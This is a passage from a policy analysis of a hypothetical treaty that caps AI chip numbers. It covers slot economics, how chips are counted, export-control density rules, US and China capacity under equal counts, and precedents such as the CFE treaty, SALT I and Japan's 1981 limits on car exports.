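The yearly value of a slot, s, is what the best new chip earns after all its costs:

s = V(new) − c(new) − K

If there were no cap and chips were plentiful, firms would keep buying them until s, the value of a slot, fell to about zero. A cap would prevent this, so s could stay high. The replacement rule is equivalent to V(old) − c(old) < s, so owners replace an old chip once it earns less than its slot is worth.

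If a GB200 rented for $4 an hour, the slot would be worth about $15,000 a year, more than the A100's $8,300. If scarcity then doubled all rents, the A100 would earn about $20,000 after running costs, but the slot would be worth about $50,000. The slot's value would more than triple because the cost of buying and running the GB200 would stay the same.

More valuable computing power also makes it worth replacing chips more often. Let X be the price of a new chip with its share of the server, and W the yearly value of the newest chip's output. An owner who replaces chips every L years pays X/L a year and also loses some output, because the average chip is slower than the newest. The best L minimises

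X/L + W × (1 − f)

where f is the average chip's performance relative to the newest, which depends on L as in the fleet model. The table uses the low rate of improvement (d = 2.3 years) and assumes that X, W and running costs stay the same from one generation to the next.

| Yearly value of output as a multiple of price (W/X) | Best time to keep a chip (years) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 | 3.7 |
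| 2 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 |

At the October 2026 rent, an H100 would earn about $24,000 a year, or 0.6 times the roughly $39,000 that the chip and its server would cost. Its owner would do best to replace it after about 5.5 years, within the four to eight years that owners probably keep chips now. If a cap doubled the value of computing power, the best replacement age would fall to just over three years. The average chip's performance would then rise from 49 to 65 percent of the newest chip's, increasing the fleet's capacity by about a third.

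### What would slow replacement down

Owners could not replace all their chips with the best ones at once, because factories could not make enough. According to Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent $47.5 billion on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 Blackwell chips in the fourth quarter of 2025. At roughly $40,000 each, that is about 1.2 million chips, or 4.8 million a year. If a worldwide cap froze the number of chips at 19 million, Nvidia would have needed about four years at that pace to replace them all with Blackwells. Output has risen since, and Google makes comparable chips, so it would take less time now. A single company or a small country could replace its chips much faster.

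Electricity is a tighter limit for many owners. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubins for a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip including the site's other equipment. An eight-chip A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts, or about 1 kilowatt per chip with cooling, so the same site could run about 100,000 A100s. If the owner replaced them with 40,000 Rubins, computing capacity would rise from about 32,000 to 160,000 H100-equivalents, but 60,000 slots would be empty for lack of electricity.

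Building work takes time too, particularly where an air-cooled hall needs liquid cooling. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found that just under 5 percent of the Grace-Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s) in the projects it tracks were in operation by July 2026. About 80 percent were in projects that companies or governments had only announced. The index lists power, land, cooling and permits among the constraints. However, it relies mostly on public information and misses many chips. It counts about 100,000 in operation, while Nvidia sold a million or more in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

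### What is one chip?

An owner short of slots will pay extra for a chip that does more, and designers can provide one by putting more silicon into each unit. How they would do this depends on whether the treaty counts dies, packages or boards. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package holds one or more dies, usually with memory, and a board holds one or more packages.

Nvidia has twice changed how it counts GPUs. It named its Blackwell racks NVL72 after the 72 packages in each one. In March 2025, Huang said that "Blackwell was named wrong" because each Blackwell GPU has two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that he apologised on stage for the change. The next rack was to be called the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it would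 still have 72 packages, as SemiAnalysis' *Jensen Math Changes Every Year* points out. Nvidia later went back to the name NVL72, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

Under a treaty that relied on the maker's own count, the number of chips in that rack would have doubled and then halved without any change to the hardware. Whether a treaty counts packages or dies also affects how fast the number of chips appears to grow. Huang said the four largest cloud companies bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and had bought 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, by March 2025. That is an increase of 38 percent in packages or 177 percent in dies. Even specialists confuse the two. Air Street Press says it counts dies, but lists an NVL72 rack as 72 GPUs, which is the number of packages.

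Nvidia planned to go further with Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, by putting four dies in each package. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack*, the company originally called the system NVL576 because its 144 packages would hold 576 dies. A single board would hold four packages, or 16 dies. But connecting and cooling four such large dies is difficult, and Nvidia has reportedly switched to a two-die design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* attributes this to SemiAnalysis and stresses that it is unofficial. TrendForce (2026) also cites a report that factory planning was still based on two dies.

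Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* describes keeping the same computing power by mounting the chip's four dies as two packages side by side on a board. Buyers in today's market would care little about the difference, but under a cap on packages, the two-package version would use an extra slot. At $15,000 a year, that slot would cost $75,000 over five years, more than the $55,000 assumed above for a whole GB200 with its server. A maker could therefore charge enough for a four-die package to make it worth producing, even if many came out faulty.

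| Hardware | Packages | Dies | H100-equivalents (16-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 1 | 8, plus 4 that mainly move data | 1.3 |
| Rubin | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Rubin Ultra, four-die design | 1 | 4 | about 8 |
| Same four dies in two packages | 2 | 4 | about 8 |
| Rack of 72 Rubins | 72 | 144 | 288 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 1 | 1 | – |

Counting dies would remove the advantage of large packages, but it would penalise makers that use many small dies. AMD's MI300X would use at least eight slots for 1.3 H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's Rubin would use two slots for 4 H100-equivalents. AMD would have a strong reason to switch to fewer, larger dies. Lithography machines can print only about 860 square millimetres at a time, which limits die size, and Nvidia's dies are already close to that limit.

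Cerebras, a US chip company, gets around this limit by leaving the wafer whole and connecting the printed areas to each other. Its WSE-3 is one piece of silicon of 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H100's die. Cerebras advertises a peak speed of 125 PFLOP/s, but the figure might be much lower under a treaty that counted only dense speeds, because the design gains speed by skipping zeros. The WSE-3 would count as one chip under a cap on packages or dies, so such a cap would give buyers a new reason to want wafer-scale processors. They are a niche product today. Air Street Press projects 242 citations of Cerebras chips in AI papers in 2026, compared with 44,715 of Nvidia's.

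### What the 2023 export rule did about chip size

US officials have already dealt with designers who adapted chips to a rule, though by making them less capable rather than more. The export controls of October 2022 applied to chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia therefore designed chips for China with slower links, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. One of these, the A800, had the same computing power as the A100. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia sold about 28,000 A800s in the last quarter of 2022, and by the end of 2023 it had sold about 240,000 A800s and H800s.

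In October 2023, BIS dropped the limit on link speed. But a limit on performance alone would have left another way around the rule. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. It therefore added a measure of performance density:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840 and a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.5. If a designer divided it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, which is below 4,800. But each would still have a density of about 19.5, so the strictest controls would cover all four. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor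 Manufacturing Equipment* describes the density threshold as "designed to preempt future workarounds".

Nvidia responded to the rule with the H20. Epoch AI's figures imply a TPP of about 2,370, and if the die is the same size as the H100's, the density is 2.9. A less strict tier of the rule starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips of that density, or at a density of 3.2 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H20 is just below both limits. Nvidia sold about 960,000 of them in 2024, with the combined capacity of 144,000 H100s, so the rule greatly reduced computing power per chip. However, Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which makes it more useful for running models than you would expect from its TPP.

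Measuring performance density would not stop designers from making chips bigger, because putting two identical dies in one package doubles both TPP and area and leaves the density unchanged. It would help define which chips are powerful enough to count toward a unit cap. If only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more counted, an owner could hold any number of chips at 4,700, and 14 of them would exceed one Rubin in total TPP. Designers might therefore offer very large chips to fill owners' slots and chips just below the threshold that need no slot.

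### Would the cap slow down chip research?

A worldwide cap would sharply reduce the number of chips sold. Makers sold about 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, a rate of nearly 11 million a year. If the cap froze the total at 19 million and chips lasted five years, owners would replace a fifth of them each year, and yearly sales would fall about 65 percent, to 3.8 million. If owners replaced chips every three years, yearly sales would be 6.3 million. Sales could be even lower in the first years, when most chips would be fairly new.

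Lower sales under the cap could leave chip designers with less money for research. A commenter quoted in the Federal Register argued similarly against US export controls, saying that American firms often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research and that this keeps them ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that trade mattered but kept the controls for security reasons. It did not estimate the effect on research.

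Makers could offset at least some of the loss by charging more. To earn the same revenue from 3.8 million chips a year as from 11 million, they would have to charge about 2.8 times as much per chip. A GB200 would then cost about $104,000, and replacing an A100 with it would be profitable if the GB200 rented for more than about $4.75 an hour. That is below $6.85, which is 2.5 times the H100's hourly rent of $2.74. However, higher prices would also lead owners to keep chips longer, and competition might stop any one maker from charging that much.

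Research budgets would not have to fall as far as revenue. In fiscal year 2025, Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development from revenue of about $130 billion, so it could lose 65 percent of its revenue and still cover that research more than three times over. Investors would not welcome this, but a company that could no longer sell more chips would have little reason to cut the research that made each one better. Some quantity limits in other industries have led sellers to improve the quality of their goods.

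The history of AI chips also suggests that performance doesn't depend closely on sales. Buyers spent about $2.7 billion on A100s in the second quarter of 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate, and more than 15 times as much on GB200s and GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. Yet the biggest recent gain in 16-bit performance came with the H100, which Nvidia designed before the boom. Later gains were smaller, even though far more money was available. Money may still have an effect, since further gains may have become harder to achieve and might have been even smaller with less research.

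On balance, the evidence weakly suggests that performance per chip would keep rising at least as fast as before for the first several years. Designs for those years would already be under way, and makers could use larger packages without waiting for better transistors. Later growth is much less certain. Fewer orders could delay new factories and manufacturing methods, although sales of phones and other products also fund these. Growth in performance per dollar or per square millimetre could slow even while performance per chip rose faster, because only gains per chip would let owners do the same computing with fewer of the chips the cap allows. If the cap covered only one country, makers could still sell to the rest of the world, and the effect on research would probably be small.

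### What does it mean to retire a chip?

Early retirement would leave many old chips that still work. The owner of an A100 that earns $8,300 a year would rather sell or store it than destroy it. A treaty must therefore specify when an old chip stops counting toward the cap and frees its slot.

If storing a retired chip were enough to free its slot, owners could build up a reserve. Suppose an owner with one million slots replaces its chips every five years, at the low rate of improvement, and stores the old ones. After five years of storing retired chips, the reserve would hold one million chips with 22 percent of the active fleet's capacity. If the owner replaced chips every two and a half years, the reserve would hold two million chips with 69 percent. The faster owners replaced their chips, the more they would gain by breaking the treaty and switching the old ones back on. The CFE counted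 tanks in designated storage towards its overall ceilings, and a chip treaty could count stored chips in the same way.

Selling an old chip to another owner under the cap would not raise the total if the buyer needed a free slot for it. If the buyer was outside the treaty, the sale would free the seller's slot while the chip kept working elsewhere. A cap on some countries could then increase the number of chips in others, where buyers would pay less for these used chips than for new ones.

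Requiring owners to destroy retired chips is the clearest rule, but inspectors would have to confirm the destruction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses tamper-resistant devices that could show how someone uses a chip, and proposes that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The facility would mostly destroy chips that still worked. If owners retired chips after five years, they would retire 200,000 of every million each year, but only about 4,000 to 8,000 would fail at the replacement rates recorded on the Delta cluster.

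Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of existing chips, a registry of owners and random inspections to check that each owner still has the registered chips. They expect a census to find most chips easily, because a few large companies hold them, but they doubt that it could rule out secret government data centres. If inspectors checked a random share p of the registered chips and n were missing, the chance of noticing at least one would be

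1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors check a random 1 percent of registered chips and 300 are missing, they have about a 95 percent chance of discovering that at least one is missing. The calculation assumes that inspectors can identify each chip and that owners can't move chips from one site to another between visits. It also covers only registered chips, so an owner who falsely reported a chip as destroyed would remove it from the inspections.

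## Who would gain computing power under equal chip counts?

Equal chip counts would favour whoever could fill their quotas with the newest chips. If the United States and China had the same number of chips, with the United States using Nvidia's 2026 chips and China using Huawei's, China would have about 15 percent as much computing power as the United States. China would still do better than it does without a cap, because Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Nvidia makes both more chips and better ones, and a unit cap would remove only the advantage in quantity.

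### Newer and older chips in one fleet

Chips within a single fleet already differ a lot. With a five-year service life and the low rate of improvement (d = 2.3 years), the newest chip is about 4.5 times as fast as the oldest. To find the newer half's share of the capacity, pair each chip in it with one that is 2.5 years older. The newer chip in each pair is 2^(2.5/2.3), or about 2.12, times as fast, so the newer half holds

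2.12 / (2.12 + 1) ≈ 68%

of the capacity. If chips improve 1.6-fold a year, it holds 76 percent.

For this reason, even an equal percentage cut in chips would take different shares of capacity from different owners. At the low rate, an owner with chips of all ages could meet a 10 percent cut by scrapping its oldest chips and lose less than 5 percent of its capacity, while an owner whose chips were all the same model would lose 10 percent.

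### Two holders with the same number of chips

Now suppose two holders have equal counts and replace their chips equally often, but one can only buy chips as good as those the other bought three years earlier. Its capacity relative to the leader's is

2^(−lag/d) = 2^(−3/2.3) ≈ 40%

As in the growth formula, the number of chips and their service life cancel.

| Lag (years) | Share of the leader's capacity, low rate | Share of the leader's capacity, high rate |
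|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 63% |
| 2 | 55% | 39% |
| 3 | 40% | 24% |
| 4 | 30% | 15% |

These shares stay constant if both sides' chips improve at the same rate. If the trailing side's chips also improve more slowly, its share falls every year. For example, if it starts with 40 percent of the leader's capacity and its best chip doubles in performance only every three years, its share falls to 28 percent after five years and 20 percent after ten.

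### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

Huawei's main AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is about four years behind. They expect it to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output.

In Epoch AI's full estimates, Huawei's chips provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.59 each. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips provide 23 million, or 3.9 each. Nvidia's lead therefore has two parts:

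26 (computing power) ≈ 3.9 (number of chips) × 6.6 (performance per chip)

Equal counts would remove the factor of 3.9 but leave the factor of 6.6, which gives the 15 percent (1/6.6). The figures for Huawei are rough because they depend partly on how much memory it smuggles in.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists the chips Huawei plans to release by 2029. The figures for the Ascend 980 are preliminary.

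| Chip | Release | 8-bit PFLOP/s | 4-bit PFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2 | 4 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 | 14 | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 | 28 | 38.4 | 3.6 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 4.5 | 13.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
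| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 22 | 8.8 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17.5-fold in 2027, but the lead depends on which chips one compares. At 8 bits, the Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 and 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT. At 4 bits, it is only 4.4 times as fast as the 960PR. The gap is also smaller in memory bandwidth, which matters for running AI agents. The 950DT has half the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, but the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's 2026 output, has only a fifth.

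Nvidia's lead might shrink after 2027. Huawei's plan implies a 7.2-fold gain at 8 bits from the Ascend 950 to the 980, in about three years. If Nvidia's best chip improved 1.6-fold a year from the Rubin, it would gain only about fourfold over the same period, and the lead would fall from 17.5-fold to about tenfold. But this compares Huawei's plans with a past trend. Epoch AI notes that Huawei must get most of its gains through 2028 from larger packages, which are harder to make without defects, and that Nvidia is enlarging its packages too.

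### Is China falling behind or becoming self-reliant?

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind. He notes that the Ascend 950 has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. He calculates that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, far more than most analysts expected, they would provide only 2 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. McGuire was arguing against looser export controls, and he wrote before Huawei brought forward the Ascend 960. However, Epoch AI's later estimates broadly agree with his. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory.

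Other evidence from 2026 suggests that China needs foreign chips less than before. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market this year. Beijing has let only a few companies buy H200s, in capped quantities. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, some strong Chinese open-weight models now run on domestic chips, and developers have begun to train some models on those chips.

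Market shares can mislead here because they often count chips rather than computing power. In *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, Baptista and Pan cite figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, or 34 percent of the total, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 percent. IDC didn't say which models Nvidia shipped. Nvidia's chips would amount to about 100,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s and 678,000 if all were H200s.

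China still depends heavily on American-designed chips for its computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have 8.8 million in 2027. About 65 percent of the 2027 total would come from US-designed chips, including smuggled chips and ones that Chinese companies rent abroad.

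So McGuire can be right about computing power while China supplies a growing share of its own chips. The size of China's stock is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two earlier estimates of 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The second depends on a guess about how many chips are in use at any moment, and other plausible guesses give 1.9 to 5.6 million. Negotiators of a unit cap would need the number of chips, which none of these estimates provides.

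### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

Huawei responds to its critics that customers use systems rather than single chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs, while Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 GPUs. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from 910Cs, and that such systems can match Nvidia's in computing capacity.

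The arithmetic supports this for a single system. McGuire puts the 910C at 80 percent of the H200's TPP, so a CloudMatrix has about 307 H100-equivalents. A rack of 72 GB200s has about 180. The lead is probably smaller in practice. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that a 910C performs only 60 percent as well as an H100.

Under a unit cap, however, the CloudMatrix would use 384 slots. An owner of GB200s could fill the same number of slots with more than five racks, totaling 960 H100-equivalents. The difference is larger for Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which holds up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. About 470 Rubins would match its 8-bit speed.

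Without a cap, a country whose chips are a sixth as fast can still match its rival by making and powering six times as many, though linking them is harder. Epoch AI explains that any GPU in an NVL72 can communicate with any other at full speed, while distant chips in a SuperPoD share connections that may be congested. Good software can reduce this problem by keeping most communication between neighbouring chips. But once both sides reached an equal cap, the country with slower chips couldn't add more, however well it linked them.

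The cap would also make Huawei's lower price less of an advantage. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At 4 bits, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950DT, so it offers 3.4 times the performance per dollar. A buyer who can only have a limited number of chips would care more about the speed of each chip.

Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a more immediate problem for it than any cap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable memory will be 73 times as large as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 but only 11 times as large in 2028. An equal cap might therefore limit China little at first and much more later, when its factories could make enough chips to reach the cap.

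Huawei could respond by putting more silicon into each package. But it put less into the Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, than into the 910C, which had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because they are less likely to be faulty. That is sensible when chips are scarce, but under a cap on packages, a package with less silicon would still count as one chip. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, though not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

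### Which companies would gain?

Among companies, those that received each new generation of chips first would have the advantage. McGuire's forecast assumes that a new Nvidia chip makes up 20 percent of the company's production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. If that is roughly right, most buyers have to wait. Under a cap, the largest cloud companies would probably get the first chips, since they place the biggest orders and could pay the most for each chip.

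Suppose two companies are each capped at 100,000 chips, all of them B300s, and one replaces half of its chips with Rubins a year before the other can. At 8 bits, the first company would have about 555,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 230,000 for its rival. At 16 bits, it would have only 1.4 times as much computing power as its rival. Without a cap, the second company could catch up at 8 bits by adding about 140,000 B300s, but under the cap it would have to wait for Rubins.

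Universities and small firms often keep older chips because they can't afford to replace them. A cap's effect on a university with 1,000 A100s would depend on whether the university could lease out its slots. If it couldn't, it would have to keep its A100s, which are equivalent to 315 H100s, or pay about $55 million for GB200s and servers, at the prices assumed earlier.

The university might gain computing power if it could lease out its slots. With GB200s renting for $4 an hour, a slot is worth about $15,000 a year, so 1,000 slots would bring in $15 million. That would pay for renting about 430 GB200s all year, which is more than 1,000 H100-equivalents and over three times the university's old computing power. But the university would no longer own the machines and would depend on a cloud company for access.

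A late entrant would be worse off if governments gave slots only to existing owners. Leasing a slot would raise the yearly cost of a GB200 from about $20,000 to $35,000. Starting with cheap used chips wouldn't help, because an A100 earns less than its slot would cost. Existing owners would give up the same $15,000 by using a slot instead of leasing it out, but they wouldn't need to raise the cash. These estimates are based on assumed prices, since no such market exists.

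### Would the side with weaker chips accept equal numbers?

China would have some reason to accept an equal cap on chip numbers, though this is an inference because no source here records its view. Without a cap, it faces a rival with more and better chips. An equal cap would stop the United States from adding chips while China caught up in number. China could then reach about 15 percent of US computing power at 2026 performance levels. This assumes that China used only Huawei's chips, so any Nvidia chips it kept or bought would raise its share.

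China might also think that a large gap in computing power matters less than it seems. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The institute attributes this partly to distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

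But by accepting, China would give up the chance to make up for weaker chips with larger numbers. It would have to trust that its chips would improve quickly enough while US export controls kept it from getting the best manufacturing equipment. A government that expected its factories to produce many more chips by 2030 would have good reason to refuse, or to ask for a cap too high to bind before then.

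China could instead ask for more slots than the United States. At the 2026 averages, equal computing power would require 6.6 Chinese slots for every American one. The United States would probably reject that ratio, because China would reach parity if it filled those slots and pull far ahead if its chips improved faster than Nvidia's.

China might care more about which chips it could put in its slots. At 8 bits, replacing an Ascend 950 with a Rubin would multiply a slot's computing power by 17.5, more than the 6.6-to-1 ratio would add. The most direct evidence that China would ask for access to better chips comes from AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Korea Times reported that, according to former Biden administration officials, Chinese officials there tied progress on safety to the removal of US chip controls. China didn't raise the controls in the AI talks of September 2026, which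 may reflect its growing confidence in its own chips. An equal cap could lead China to raise them again, because once its slots were full, it could add computing power only by using better chips.

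## What happened under other limits that counted units?

Owners and makers usually kept improving each item when a limit counted items, but often not because of the limit. The best evidence that a limit caused improvement comes from the limit on Japan's car exports to the United States in the 1980s. In the first year, better cars accounted for about two-thirds of the price rise that the economist Robert Feenstra attributed to the limit. American missiles improved much more around the time of SALT I, the 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Warheads per American missile rose about fourfold between 1967 and 1979, but the United States had begun adding them before it signed.

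### Tanks under the CFE ceilings

In principle, the CFE's counting rule gave armies a reason to use their full allowance on better tanks, but most armies had fewer tanks than they were allowed. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* lists entitlements and holdings in January 1999 for NATO and its three new members, Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary.

| Category | Entitlement | Holdings | Share used |
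|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 22,664 | 16,540 | 73% |
| Artillery | 21,503 | 16,403 | 76% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 35,039 | 25,185 | 72% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,288 | 1,367 | 60% |
| Combat aircraft | 7,532 | 4,587 | 61% |
| US tanks only | 4,006 | 846 | 21% |

The United States could have brought another 3,160 tanks into the treaty's area without removing any, so it had no reason under the treaty to retire an old tank early or pay extra for a better one.

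The unused allowance grew. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty*, the 22 NATO members in the treaty held 61,281 items across its five kinds of equipment in January 2007, or 60 percent of their limit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *CFE 2015* (2015) reported that the number of US tanks declared in Europe had risen from 9 to 61 in a year. The 61 tanks were still less than 2 percent of the original US entitlement.

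The treaty forced large cuts at first, but the end of the Cold War and smaller defence budgets probably explain most of the later decline. By 2008 the parties had eliminated about 18,000 more items than the treaty required.

In the early 1990s, when the ceilings did bind, NATO complied by destroying its worst tanks, much as the owner of a capped chip fleet would scrap its worst chips. The United States and Germany gave surplus M60 and Leopard 1 tanks to allies such as Greece and Turkey, which scrapped older M47s and M48s to make room. Before signing, the Soviet Union reduced its count by moving tens of thousands of pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply.

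Russia was closer to its limits than NATO, using 82 percent of its allowance in 2007, but it objected mainly to the treaty's geographic restrictions. Graef explains that separate ceilings for the northern and southern flanks restricted where Russia could move equipment within its own territory. He also notes that political differences kept the parties from adapting the treaty to new technology, and that any successor would have to cover long-range precision weapons and uncrewed systems. Long-range missiles were outside the CFE's five categories, so an army could add them without using any of its allowance.

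### Missile launchers and warheads under SALT I

SALT I counted launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep its 1,054 silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles and the Soviet Union its 1,618. Each side could add submarine tubes if it dismantled an equal number of older launchers, up to a limit of 710 tubes for the United States, which had 656, and 950 for the Soviet Union, which had 740. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads each missile carried.

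By then, engineers had developed the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A missile with three warheads still used one launcher. The table uses yearly estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. It adds together the figures for land-based and submarine-based missiles and leaves out bombers.

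| End of year | US missile launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 788 | 773 |
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,900 | 1,678 | 1,648 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

The number of American launchers didn't change for twelve years, while the average number of warheads per missile rose from one to 4.2. Growth was fastest between 1970 and 1975, when warheads per missile doubled about every three years, not far from the low rate for AI chips of a doubling every 2.3 years. That growth couldn't last because a missile can lift only a limited number of warheads, and it slowed sharply once the United States had refitted the missiles it planned to.

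The Soviet Union started later, and its missiles carried about one warhead each until 1974. Over the next five years, the number of Soviet launchers grew by about 6 percent, while the number of missile warheads grew 2.7-fold.

The Soviet figures are less certain than the American ones because the Soviet government published almost nothing about its forces. For missiles with MIRVs, the estimates use either the number of warheads each type could carry or the number that treaty rules assigned to it. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, think it unlikely that every Soviet missile carried its maximum. The US Defense Department's unclassified figures, which include bombers, are lower for both countries but also rise steeply, from 4,500 American and 1,000 Soviet warheads in late 1967 to 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979.

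Counting warheads also overstates the gain by some measures. The Minuteman II carried one warhead with a yield of about 1.2 megatons. The Minuteman III that replaced it carried three of about 0.17 megatons each, so it could hit three times as many targets with less than half the explosive power. The gain from better chips similarly depends on the measure, since peak speed and capacity for running agents can rise at quite different rates.

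The freeze almost certainly did not cause the United States to switch to MIRVs. The country had stopped adding launchers in 1967, five years before the agreement, and the first Minuteman III went on alert in August 1970, 21 months before the signing. By the end of 1971, American missiles already carried about 3,100 warheads. FAS's *SALT 1* describes a "vigorous program" of fitting MIRVs during the negotiations, and one purpose of the new warheads was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* points instead to a delay of about a year in opening the talks, during which the United States successfully tested MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union. The negotiators then left MIRVs out of the agreement, which the article says seriously undercut the value of the limits on launchers.

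The case that the freeze had a causal effect is stronger for the Soviet Union. According to FAS, it had been deploying about 200 new ICBMs a year during the talks. Once it couldn't build more silos, it could add land-based warheads only by putting more on each missile. But it would have had good reason to copy an American technology even without a freeze, and there is no similar country without a freeze to compare it with.

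The agreement did contain one limit on quality, which barred the parties from significantly enlarging their silos. According to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)*, they understood this to mean that a silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 percent. Soviet designers largely got around the limit with the SS-19 missile, which used the space inside a silo more fully and could therefore go into converted SS-11 silos. The SS-19 carried about three times the SS-11's payload and up to six MIRVs, while most SS-11s had a single warhead. A rule on the size of a chip package would encourage chip designers to respond the same way. The two governments eventually limited warheads as well as launchers in the START I treaty of 1991, almost two decades after SALT I.

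### Japanese car exports to the United States

In May 1981, under pressure from Congress and the Reagan administration, Japan agreed to limit the number of cars it exported to the United States. The limit for the first year, which began in April, was 1.68 million passenger cars, or 1,832,500 vehicles including utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico. The limit clearly held imports down. Feenstra (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81*, reports that imports fell 9 percent that year to about 1,833,300, after average growth of 14 percent a year between 1978 and 1980.

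Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry gave each manufacturer a share of the total but didn't limit the value of the cars. Economic theory predicts that makers will then export better cars. Suppose the right to export one car becomes worth $1,000, whatever the car. A $5,000 model then costs $6,000 and a $10,000 model costs $11,000. The cheaper car's price has risen 20 percent and the more expensive car's only 10 percent, so more buyers will choose the more expensive one. A slot under a chip cap would have the same effect, because it would cost the same whichever chip filled it. A percentage tariff wouldn't cause this shift, because it raises both prices in the same proportion.

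To test this, Feenstra had to separate better cars from higher prices for the same cars. He used a hedonic regression, a statistical method that treats a product's price as the sum of what its features are worth. With data on 22 Japanese models in two years, he estimated an equation of the form

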